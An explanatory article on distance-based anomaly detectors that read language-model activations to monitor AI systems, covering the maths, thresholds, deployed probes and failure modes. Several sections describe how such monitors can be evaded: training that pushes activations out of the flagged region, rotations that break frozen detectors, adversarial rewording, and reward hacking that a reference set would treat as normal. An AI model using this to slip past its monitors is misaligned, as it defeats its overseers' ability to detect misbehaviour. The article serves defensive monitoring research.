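# Distance-based anomaly detection in embedding spaces that the monitored model helps shape

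## How a distance-based monitor works, and who shapes the space it uses

Distance-based anomaly detection is a family of statistical methods that find unusual cases by measuring how far each new case lies from a collection of ordinary ones. In AI safety, the cases are internal states of a neural network, usually a large language model. The monitor stores a record of the numbers the network computes during normal use and raises an alarm when the numbers for a new input fall far outside that record. The approach is attractive mainly because developers do not have to list in advance every way an AI system might misbehave. The main difficulty is that the distances are meaningful only within a space produced by the network's own training. Further training can rearrange that space, and an opponent, or the network itself, can influence where an input lands in it.

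### Activations and the space they lie in

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, the embedding space of that layer, and *d* is often in the thousands. The model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, determine which point each input maps to.

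*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as opaque to human readers and presents a tool that translates them into text. A distance detector needs no such translation, only that ordinary inputs land in one region of the embedding space and strange ones land elsewhere. Nothing guarantees this, since training usually rewards a model for predicting text or completing tasks, not for keeping unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones.

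### Building the detector

To build a distance detector, engineers run a reference set of normal examples through the network and save the activations at a chosen layer. They fit a statistical summary to those activations, score each new input by how far its activations are from the summary, and flag any input whose score exceeds a threshold.

A text of a thousand tokens produces a thousand activations per layer, and a distance-based monitor has to turn them into one score. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, average the activations of all the tokens and measure the distance of the average. This can miss anomalies in long inputs, because ten strange tokens among ten thousand barely move the mean. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found the same dilution with probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled activations,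 and got better results on long texts by keeping the highest-scoring tokens. Averaging dilutes the signal for a distance detector in the same way, though their experiments did not include one. Taking the maximum token score, however, makes false alarms more likely as texts get longer. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless text of a hundred tokens would set one off 63% of the time, so the threshold has to apply to the whole input.

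The best-known distance is the one that the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. Write $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for the reference activations. The detector stores their mean and their covariance matrix, which records how much they spread in each direction:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \mu)(h_i - \mu)^\top$$

The score of a new activation $h$ is then

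$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small number that the engineers choose. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the plain Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean in units of the reference set's own spread in each direction.

In a two-dimensional example, normal activations have mean zero and uncorrelated axes, with a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second (standard deviations of 10 and 1). The point (10, 0) has Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{100/100} = 1$, and the point (0, 6) has distance $\sqrt{36/1} = 6$. The first point is farther from the centre in ordinary Euclidean distance, at 10 against 6, but the second has the larger Mahalanobis distance because normal activations often vary by 10 units along the first axis and almost never by 6 units along the second.

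The term $\lambda I$, known as covariance regularisation, is needed because reference sets are often too small for the space. A thousand reference activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions leave at least 3,097 directions in which the data show no variation. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so the distance cannot be computed without $\lambda I$. Even with more data, some directions have a tiny measured variance, and dividing by it turns small differences into huge distances. Adding $\lambda$ to every variance keeps the divisor from falling below $\lambda$. It also changes how far some points are relative to others. With $\lambda = 1$, the distance of the point (0, 6) falls from 6 to $\sqrt{36/2} \approx 4.24$, while that of (10, 0) hardly changes. As $\lambda$ grows very large, the ranking of inputs approaches the ranking by ordinary distance.

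Many versions store several means. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes the standard form for image classifiers, which uses one mean per class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. An input's score is its distance to the nearest class mean. The paper leaves out the square root when computing this distance, which does not change how inputs rank but does change the threshold value.

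The k-nearest-neighbour distance does away with means and covariances altogether. The detector keeps the reference activations themselves and computes

$$D_k(h) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

where $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest reference activation to $h$. Some versions first scale every activation to length one, so that only its direction counts. This distance handles shapes that a single mean describes badly. Suppose that normal activations form two tight clusters around (−10, 0) and (10, 0). Their mean is the origin, so a new activation at the origin has Mahalanobis distance zero, although no normal input ever landed near it. Its nearest-neighbour distance is about 10. In exchange, the detector must store and search the reference set, and its ordinary ruler ignores the difference in spread that made (0, 6) stand out above. A small $k$ also lets a few odd examples in the reference set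 make their whole neighbourhood look normal.

### Thresholds, and how to judge a detector

The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. People usually set the threshold by choosing a tolerable false positive rate, the share of normal cases wrongly flagged. In the two-dimensional example, if the normal activations follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the chance that one lies beyond Mahalanobis distance $t$ is $e^{-t^2/2}$. Setting this to 1% gives $t = \sqrt{2 \ln 100} \approx 3.03$. At this threshold, the point (10, 0) passes and the point (0, 6) sets off the alarm.

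In thousands of dimensions, a distance-based detector can miss a large change along one direction, even one that would be obvious in two dimensions, because it adds up evidence over all the directions. The squared distance of a normal point from the mean is a sum of *d* terms that each average 1, so a typical normal point lies near distance $\sqrt{d}$, and almost none lie close to the mean. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical distance is 64, with a spread of only about 0.7 either way, and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is about 65.6. Moving a typical normal activation 6 standard deviations along a single direction raises its distance only to about 64.3, well inside the normal range. Reaching the threshold would take a move of nearly 15 standard deviations. The detector could therefore miss misbehaviour that shows up along a single direction.

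These figures assume Gaussian data, and real activations often are not Gaussian. Müller and Hein found that in some of the image models they checked, the lengths of the activations had much heavier tails than the fitted Gaussian implied. Engineers can set a more reliable threshold from data. They score, say, 10,000 normal inputs that were not used in the fitting, and set the threshold at the hundredth-highest score, for a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The inputs have to be fresh because the mean and covariance are fitted to the reference set, which makes that set's own distances too small. With only 100 fresh inputs, a 1% threshold would depend on a single example. The false-alarm rate also holds only while later traffic resembles the sample. Kramár and colleagues deliberately chose their probes' thresholds on data of a different kind from their test data, so that the test results would not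 overstate the probes' performance.

The false positive rate doesn't count missed bad cases, so evaluating a monitor also requires recall, the share of bad cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The tolerable false positive rate depends on how rare bad cases are. If one request in a thousand is bad, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch 900 of the 1,000 bad requests in a million and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones, so about one alarm in twelve will be real.

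Researchers who want to compare monitors without fixing a threshold report the AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random normal one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that matter in practice. If the scores of normal and bad cases follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only about 30% of bad cases at a 1% false positive rate.

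Research on images customarily uses "false positive rate" in the reverse sense. Müller and Hein set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, and their "false positive rate" is the share of novel inputs that also pass. In the terms used here, that threshold has a false positive rate of 5%, and the share of novel inputs that pass is one minus recall. A false positive rate of 5% is far too high for a monitor that blocks requests to a popular chatbot.

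### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe ones

Probes use the same activations as distance detectors, but they estimate whether one named property is present rather than how unfamiliar the activations are. They also need training examples with and without that property, while a distance detector needs only normal examples. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline method, which is to train a logistic regression classifier on one layer's activations from a labelled dataset. This gives a direction $w$ and an offset $b$, and the probe's score for an activation $h$ rises with $w^\top h + b$.

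In the two-dimensional example, suppose that large values along the first axis indicate the property of interest, such as a request for malicious code. A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$ gives (10, 0) a score of 10 and (0, 6) a score of zero. The distance detector ranks (0, 6) above (10, 0), even though both monitors are working as designed.

An alarm from a distance detector is not in itself evidence of harm. A harmless question may land far from everything in the reference set because it is in a language the set lacks, involves an unusual file format, or comes from a new kind of customer. Yang and colleagues separate unusual prompts from harmful ones in their guard, which screens prompts before they reach a chatbot. They fit one mean to known safe prompts and another to known unsafe prompts, and the distance test flags only prompts that lie far from both. A familiar kind of dangerous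 request lies close to the unsafe mean, so an ordinary classifier in the same guard has to catch it. The distance test is meant to catch jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) of a kind absent from the guard's training.

A distance-based detector can also miss harmful behaviour that is common. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the test of its work instead of doing the work, for example by copying a solution from memory. The paper reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three common benchmarks. A reference set drawn from those runs without careful filtering would be full of cheating, and a distance detector fitted to it would treat cheating as normal. Goodfire used probes instead, after first finding a direction that accompanies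 cheating by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The probes caught cases that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning. But this approach required knowing what to look for and having examples of it. A distance detector requires neither, so it remains of interest for misbehaviour that nobody has yet identified.

### Whose activations the monitor reads

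Either kind of monitor can read the activations of the monitored model, meaning the AI system whose behaviour it checks, or those of a separate model that processes the same text. Yang and colleagues use a separate model. They measure distances in the embedding space of a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters, which they trained as a guard that can be placed in front of a much larger chatbot. Training the chatbot does not change the guard's embedding space. But the guard processes only the text, so it has no access to anything the chatbot computes but does not write down.

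Reading the monitored model's own activations gives access to that hidden part and adds little computation, since the model has to compute them anyway. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every request with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service, while their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers whose performance they match. In 4,096 dimensions, a Mahalanobis detector needs about 17 million multiplications per score, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe, but this is still little next to the billions that a large model performs for every token. Reading the model's own activations also makes the monitor dependent on the model, because whatever changes the model may also change the measurements that the monitor uses.

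The two sources can complement each other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that probes on a model's own activations pick up different signals from separately trained classifier models, and that combining the two can resist attacks better than using either alone. Their evidence concerns probes, so expecting the same of distances would be an inference.

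### Activation monitors in use in 2026

Activation monitoring has moved from research into everyday use in the form of probes. Google DeepMind's work with Kramár and colleagues led to the use of probes in the public versions of its Gemini model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the design that performed best in their study, requests with low probe scores go through, those with high scores are flagged, and a language model examines the uncertain cases in between. Fewer than a tenth of requests go to the language model, and the combination misses fewer attacks than the language model alone. Probes trained on short texts failed on long ones until the researchers changed the design, and their methods did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

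Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's system, which targets requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, a hundredth of the 5% false alarm rate implied by the custom in image research. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a commentator's digest, notes that both companies' papers deal with misuse by people and that neither considers whether further training might teach a model to evade its probes.

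Later in the year, companies used such monitors to check the models' own conduct. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a stack of checks on the company's internal traffic, with activation probes at the bottom, beneath automated reviewers, automated investigators and human staff. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, classifiers inspect internal activity at every token the model generates, and staff have 30 minutes to show that a high-priority alert is false before they must pause the activity. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. SecurityWeek calls the escalated cases "anomalies", but a classifier trained to recognise trouble is a probe in the sense used here and need not measure distance from a reference set.

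Monitoring has shifted toward models' internals partly because their written reasoning has become less dependable. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey concludes that methods that inspect activations directly have become more urgent. A distance detector could run on the same activations as the probes now in service, but the probes' track record would be only indirect evidence of how well the detector works.

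### How the space can change

Ordinary training is the most common cause of representation drift, in which the same inputs move to different places in the embedding space. Developers update a model to add knowledge, improve its coding or correct its tone, and each update changes the weights that determine those places. Suppose an update only swaps the two axes of the earlier example. Later layers can compensate exactly, so the model's answers stay the same and no test of its outputs would reveal the change. But a frozen monitor, one the developers have not updated, now gives badly wrong results. The harmless input once at (10, 0) moves to (0, 10) and gets a distance of 10, while the strange input once at (0, 6) moves to (6, 0) and passes with a distance of 0.6.

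Refitting the monitor, by recomputing its mean and covariance from the updated model, gives 1 and 6 again. Refitting keeps the plain Mahalanobis distance the same under any reversible linear change of the space. Real updates are rarely this simple, and refitting cannot help where the new weights map different inputs to the same point, a failure known as feature collapse.

Training that uses the monitor's score shapes the embedding space more directly. Developers might add a penalty to the training objective whenever the monitor raises an alarm, hoping to remove the behaviour behind it. The penalty falls if the model stops misbehaving, but it also falls if the model carries on and its activations move to where the monitor no longer reacts. The objective by itself does not distinguish between these outcomes. The second outcome is evasion, and it requires no intention on the model's part, because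 training keeps whatever weights lower the penalty. Developers also select for low scores without an explicit penalty if they discard flagged training runs or release only versions of a model that pass the monitor. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, an opinion post by an interpretability researcher, raises the concern that models will learn to game an internal monitor if passing it becomes a condition for release.

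An opponent outside the company usually cannot change the weights but can choose the inputs. The map from text to activations then stays fixed, and the opponent looks for a wording that preserves the harmful request but produces an activation in the normal region. That region can be large. In the example, with the threshold at 3.03, an activation can move 30 units along the first axis without setting off an alarm if it stays near zero on the second. Whether a harmful request can get there and still work depends on the model, and an opponent with a copy of the weights can search for such a request systematically. Some opponents can also alter the space by getting examples into the training data. Outsiders can influence a separate guard too. The one that Yang and colleagues built updates its own weights when it detects an unfamiliar prompt, so people who send it such prompts help shape the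 space it uses to measure unfamiliarity.

The last influence is the monitored model's own processing while it runs. In a language model, the activation at each token depends on all the text before it, including text the model has written. Even with the same weights and user request, a different line of reasoning puts later tokens at different points in the embedding space. On a long task, the model may write many thousands of tokens before it takes a consequential step, and by then it has written most of the text that affects the monitor's reading.

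## When distance in a learned space tracks novelty: mathematical results

An update can preserve all the information in an embedding space and still change which inputs look unusual. The swap of two axes described earlier is a simple example. Mathematics can show which of these changes a detector withstands and what properties a space needs for distance to track novelty. Most of the results directly concern densities and distances, so we can apply them to distance detectors without inferring anything from probes.

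### Why knowing the normal distribution is not enough

Many anomaly detectors fit a probability density to normal data and flag points where the density is low. The Mahalanobis detector is one of them. If it models normal activations as a Gaussian, the log density at $h$ is a constant minus $D(h)^2/2$, so ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by density.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that such detectors can fail even when the fitted density is exactly right. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates that define volume. Suppose an invertible function $f$ gives every point $x$ new coordinates $f(x)$. No information is lost, because the inverse of $f$ recovers the old coordinates. The density nevertheless becomes

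$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches volume near $x$. Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

In one dimension, let $X$ follow a standard normal distribution. Its density is about 0.399 at 0 and about 0.0000015 at 5, roughly 270,000 times lower. Suppose we replace each value $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the share of the distribution that lies below $x$. The slope of $\Phi$ at $x$ is the density $p_X(x)$, and dividing the original density by this slope gives the new density, $p_X(x)/p_X(x) = 1$ everywhere. The value 0 moves to 0.5 and the value 5 moves to 0.9999997, but both now have density 1, so density gives no basis for flagging either.

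Distance from the mean works slightly better in this case, because $\Phi$ preserves order and 5 still ends up at the edge of the range. But the margin between the anomaly and the threshold nearly disappears. For a 1% false positive rate, the change of coordinates moves the threshold from 2.58 standard deviations to 1.715, and the anomaly from 5 to 1.732.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is a continuous, invertible map that exchanges their densities, and so reverses their order, while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. For example, suppose normal activations follow a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 along each axis. An anomaly lies at distance 4 from the mean, and a normal point lies at distance 1 in the same direction. Each point can be given two new coordinates. The first is $u = e^{-r^2/2}$, the share of normal points that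 lie farther from the mean than the point's own distance $r$. The second is the point's direction, as a fraction of a full turn measured from the direction opposite the anomaly. In these coordinates, normal points fill a unit square evenly. The normal point has $u \approx 0.61$ and the anomaly has $u \approx 0.0003$.

We can swap the two points by twisting a disc centred on their midpoint, with a rotation of half a turn at their distance from the centre and none at the rim. The twist preserves area, so the square stays evenly filled, and converting back to the original coordinates gives the same Gaussian cloud. Engineers who refit a Mahalanobis detector to this cloud will get the same mean and covariance. But the anomaly will now score 1, below the threshold of 3.03, and the normal point will score 4 and set off the alarm.

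Le Lan and Dinh also show how to give points almost any chosen densities with maps that alter a single coordinate. These maps are contrived, and the proofs give no reason to think that ordinary training produces them. But their existence rules out any guarantee based only on knowing the distribution of normal activations. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that the method does not carry over directly to discrete data such as text, though they point out that the choice of tokens affects probabilities in a similar way. Activations are vectors in a continuous space, so the argument is relevant to the densities that a detector fits to them.

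### Should a detector ignore the choice of coordinates?

The failure counts against density detectors only if their results should be the same in all coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh state the principle that, with unlimited data and model capacity, no continuous invertible change of coordinates should affect the result. They argue by analogy with classification, where a photograph of a dog should be classified as a dog however the file encodes it. Whether the photograph is an anomaly should likewise depend on what it shows.

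Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) accept the principle in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* and give an example with real images. They converted 20 photographs from red-green-blue values to hue, saturation and value, another standard way to encode colour. This changed the photographs' log densities by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. In an earlier, widely cited experiment, the average scores of a dataset familiar to the model and an unfamiliar one differed by 1.07 bits. A change of colour format can therefore change whether some images are classed as anomalous. Dauncey and colleagues propose scoring an input by the gradient of its log density with respect to the model's weights. The determinant does not depend on the weights, so it drops out of the gradient. However, the gradient's size depends on how engineers scale the weights, which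 is also an arbitrary choice.

Taken literally, the principle is too strong. By the swapping result, a continuous change of coordinates can exchange any two points while leaving the normal distribution unchanged. If a detector uses only that distribution, and its scores stay the same under every such change, it must give all points the same score. A useful detector must therefore use other information or let some changes of coordinates affect its scores.

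Le Lan and Dinh suggest supplying more information by dividing the density of normal data by the density of a background distribution that represents anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same determinant, which cancels in the ratio. But developers then have to guess what anomalies look like, which removes much of the appeal of anomaly detection. Dauncey and colleagues add that the guess often makes the result depend on the coordinates again. For example, one method builds its background by replacing random pixels with uniformly distributed values, and what counts as uniform depends on the colour format.

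A distance detector takes the other option, which is to accept that some coordinates are better than others. Researchers who compare neural networks face the same choice. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that it is often unclear which changes a comparison should ignore. Shuffling an image's pixels is mathematically a rotation and loses no information, yet it destroys the spatial structure that makes the image useful. Deleting an irrelevant coordinate loses information but may do no harm. A distance detector's geometry is thus an assumption about which differences matter. When the detector reads the monitored model's activations, that assumption comes from the model's training, which usually serves purposes unrelated to monitoring.

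### What refitting restores

Even without a guarantee against every change, a detector may withstand the changes that models actually undergo. Linear ones are the easiest to analyse. Suppose an update moves every activation $h$ to $h' = Ah + b$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ a fixed shift. The refitted mean is $\mu' = A\mu + b$ and the refitted covariance is $\Sigma' = A\Sigma A^\top$. Without regularisation, the squared distance is

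$$(h'-\mu')^\top \Sigma'^{-1}(h'-\mu') = (h-\mu)^\top A^\top (A^\top)^{-1}\Sigma^{-1}A^{-1}A\,(h-\mu) = (h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

When the detector's $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are refitted to the transformed embeddings, every $A$ cancels and each input's score is unchanged. A frozen detector keeps the old $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so $A$ does not cancel and the scores can change. Linear probes behave similarly. Replacing the direction $w$ with $(A^\top)^{-1}w$ and adjusting the offset restores a probe's scores, but a frozen probe keeps the old direction.

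A 90-degree rotation has the same effect on the earlier example as the axis swap. The frozen detector gives the anomaly at (0, 6) a score of 0.6 and the typical normal point at (10, 0) a score of 10, and refitting restores the scores to 6 and 1, respectively. At the old threshold of 3.03, the frozen detector would flag about 76% of normal traffic, so the engineers would soon notice the failure. A change that moved only the anomalies would not cause these false alarms.

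Rotations of this kind occur in practice. In most current language models, each layer takes its input from a running activation called the residual stream and adds its output back to it. Before a layer uses the stream, RMSNorm rescales the activation to a standard length. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the whole stream by multiplying the weights that produce it by a rotation matrix and the weights that use it by the inverse. Rotation does not change an activation's length, so RMSNorm works as before and the model's output stays the same. The aim is to spread out unusually large values so that the model can run with 4-bit numbers, which makes it cheaper. *ARO* (2026) explains that the rotation has to be the same everywhere, from the token embeddings to the final output layer. Some models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so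 treats one direction differently from the rest. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), engineers must first rewrite such a model in an equivalent form. A team could rotate a model to save money and confirm that its answers are the same, but still leave a frozen detector useless.

Regularisation limits what refitting can restore. With the term $\lambda I$, the scores still survive rotations, because for a rotation $Q$ the matrix $Q\Sigma Q^\top + \lambda I$ equals $Q(\Sigma + \lambda I)Q^\top$. They do not survive stretching or shrinking. Return to the unrotated example and set $\lambda = 0.01$. The anomaly's score is $6/\sqrt{1 + 0.01} \approx 5.97$. Now let an update shrink the second axis a hundredfold. The anomaly moves to (0, 0.06) and the variance along that axis falls to 0.0001. After refitting, the score is

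$$\frac{0.06}{\sqrt{0.0001 + 0.01}} \approx 0.6$$

The typical normal point at (10, 0) still scores 1, so the anomaly now looks more ordinary than a normal point. The two points still differ, and a detector with $\lambda = 0$ would give the anomaly its old score of 6. But $\lambda$ is a hundred times larger than the remaining variance on the second axis, so differences along that axis add very little to the score.

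A model's activations can also be rescaled unevenly without changing its output. After RMSNorm, many models multiply each coordinate by a learned scale. Dividing one scale by 100 and multiplying the matching weights in the next layer by 100 leaves the result the same. Ashkboos and colleagues move all of these scales into the next layer's weights. A detector that reads activations just after this scaling would then measure distances in a space with different proportions. The residual stream itself can't be rescaled unevenly in this way without changing the output, because RMSNorm would then divide by a different length.

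Engineers could respond by lowering $\lambda$. In the example, $\lambda = 0.000001$ restores the score to 5.97. With thousands of directions, however, a very small $\lambda$ brings back the inflated distances that regularisation is meant to prevent. Scaling $\lambda$ with the average variance helps only if the whole space shrinks evenly.

Small reference sets make the choice harder. *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (2023) repeats an objection from earlier work on comparing networks, that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change gives the same result for every representation with more dimensions than data points. The Mahalanobis distance has a similar defect. If a detector has $n$ reference activations in general position in a space with at least $n-1$ dimensions, and computes unregularised distances within the subspace they span, every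 activation lies exactly $\sqrt{n-1}$ from the mean. With 1,000 reference activations in 4,096 dimensions, each scores about 31.6, so the scores can't be used to tell which of them is unusual. Complete linear invariance is therefore useful only with plentiful data, and a detector with too little data has to rely on the scale of the space it is given.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) recommends a weaker requirement for comparing networks, that rotations should not change the result. A refitted nearest-neighbour detector meets this requirement because rotations preserve all Euclidean distances, but it does not withstand uneven stretching. Suppose two new points, (3, 0) and (0, 6), both have their nearest reference activation at the origin, so their distances are 3 and 6. If the second axis shrinks a hundredfold, the distances become 3 and 0.06. Collecting the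 reference activations again from the updated model does not help.

The table shows how the scores of refitted detectors respond. A frozen detector's scores can change in every row.

| Change to the space | Mahalanobis, $\lambda = 0$ | Mahalanobis, fixed $\lambda > 0$ | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift or rotation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Same rescaling in all directions | Unchanged | Can change | All distances rescale, ranking unchanged |
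| Uneven stretching or shrinking | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Curved but invertible map | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The nearest-neighbour column is for plain Euclidean distance. The version that first scales every activation to length one gives the same scores after a uniform rescaling about the origin, but a shift can change them.

### Feature collapse and the two-sided condition

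Refitting does not solve feature collapse, in which a network maps different inputs to the same or nearly the same representation. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) explains that collapse harms a detector when unfamiliar inputs land in the region that familiar ones occupy.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier only on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A network can tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and the dogs' activations overlapped heavily with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) compares small networks that perform equally well on a toy problem and concludes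 that test accuracy alone cannot detect this kind of feature collapse.

The usual mathematical remedy is a two-sided condition on the network, called the bi-Lipschitz condition. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, write it as

$$L_1\, d_X(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d_X(x_1, x_2)$$

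for all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. Here $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $d_X$ is a distance between inputs, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, because inputs that are far apart must have activations that are far apart. The upper bound prevents the opposite fault, in which a trivial change to an input, such as faint noise in an image, throws its activation a long way off and causes a false alarm. A tight upper bound can itself do damage. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* warns that a small $L_2$ concentrates activations around their mean and makes collapse worse.

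Together, the two bounds give a condition under which a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ must succeed. Suppose that, measured by $d_X$, every normal input lies within $s$ of some reference input and every anomaly lies at least $r$ from every reference input. A normal input then scores at most $L_2 s$ and an anomaly scores at least $L_1 r$, so some threshold separates the two groups perfectly if $r/s > L_2/L_1$. This guarantee does not extend to the Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier example with two clusters, a point in the empty space between them scored zero despite lying far from every reference activation.

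Liu and colleagues show how to obtain such constants for networks built from residual blocks, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$. If the correction never changes by more than $\alpha$ times the change in its input, with $\alpha$ below 1, each block multiplies distances by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. These factors compound, so with 32 blocks and $\alpha = 0.1$, the overall factor can lie between about 0.034 and 21, and $L_2/L_1$ is about 615. The guarantee would then cover only anomalies more than 600 times as far from the reference set as normal inputs are. Actual networks may do much better than this worst case, but the proof does not guarantee it. The proof also assumes that activations have as many dimensions as inputs. Liu and colleagues note that most networks compress their inputs, which makes strict preservation of distance impossible, and that forcing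 $\alpha$ very low leaves a network able to do little more than copy its input. They aim for approximate preservation instead. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found in experiments with image networks that such constraints reduce collapse, mostly because of the residual connections.

### The missing distance between texts

How useful the condition is depends on the choice of $d_X$. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) observes that a suitable distance is hard to find for complex data, and that the common technique for enforcing the condition implies Euclidean distance between inputs. Even for images, this is a poor measure of difference in content, since shifting a photograph a few pixels to the left can change most of its pixel values.

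Choosing a suitable distance is even harder for text. A simple option is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two texts have different tokens. By this measure "do not delete the backups" and "do now delete the backups" are almost identical, while "erase every saved copy" is far from both. A network that preserved this distance would keep paraphrases apart and could place opposite instructions close together. Liu and colleagues say that the distance between sentences should reflect meaning instead of edits. But in practice engineers measure similarity of meaning with another trained model's embeddings, so they would be using one learned space to validate another.

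*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) estimates a lower bound in language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, with Hamming distance as $d_X$. For sampled pairs of prompts of equal length, it divides the distance between the last tokens' activations by the number of differing tokens, and takes the lowest 1% of these ratios as the estimate. The estimate fell as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, especially in the larger models. Part of the fall may be arithmetic, because two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so the divisor grows with length even if the activations stay equally far apart. The gaps between the closest activations, relative to the activations' average norm, were fairly stable across prompt lengths.

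Even a distance that measures meaning well might not be enough to monitor an AI agent's conduct. Two transcripts of a coding task can be nearly the same in topic, vocabulary and style, even though the agent quietly copies the answer in one of them. To detect the copying, the distance between the two would have to be large, and anyone who could compute such a distance would already have a working detector.

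### What a layer has discarded

If two inputs produce identical activations at a layer, every score computed from those activations is identical too, whatever the formula. The same limit applies to whole groups of inputs. Let $P$ be the distribution of activations for normal inputs and $Q$ the distribution for bad ones. Their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one region of the space. A detector flags the activations in some region, so

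$$\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

If the total variation distance is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of bad cases. A better formula or a larger reference set cannot raise this limit, but reading from elsewhere in the network might. Later layers compute their activations from earlier ones, so the full set of activations at a later layer cannot contain any information about the input that the earlier set lacked. But a single token's activation can gain information in later layers, because attention brings it in from other tokens.

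Li and colleagues tried to estimate this limit for four image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of both normal and anomalous images, although a real detector would never have the anomalous ones, and tested it on new images. Even this classifier made errors on difficult datasets, and they call the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score irreducible. That claim is slightly too strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate activations that a linear one cannot.

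They also found that the activations contained information the Mahalanobis distance did not use. When they kept only the directions that best revealed a given set of anomalies, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best directions for one kind of anomaly made detection of other kinds worse, so engineers cannot choose the best directions without knowing which kind of anomaly they are looking for. The way activations vary together can also carry information that a score based on one activation's distance from the mean may miss.

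Complete loss of the difference between two prompts appears to be very rare in language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, a model almost surely gives different prompts different last-token activations. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of landing in. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that keep the prompts apart, then shows that gradient descent does not move randomly chosen weights into that set. The result can fail if someone deliberately gives two tokens identical embeddings, for example, and the proof does not cover rounding.

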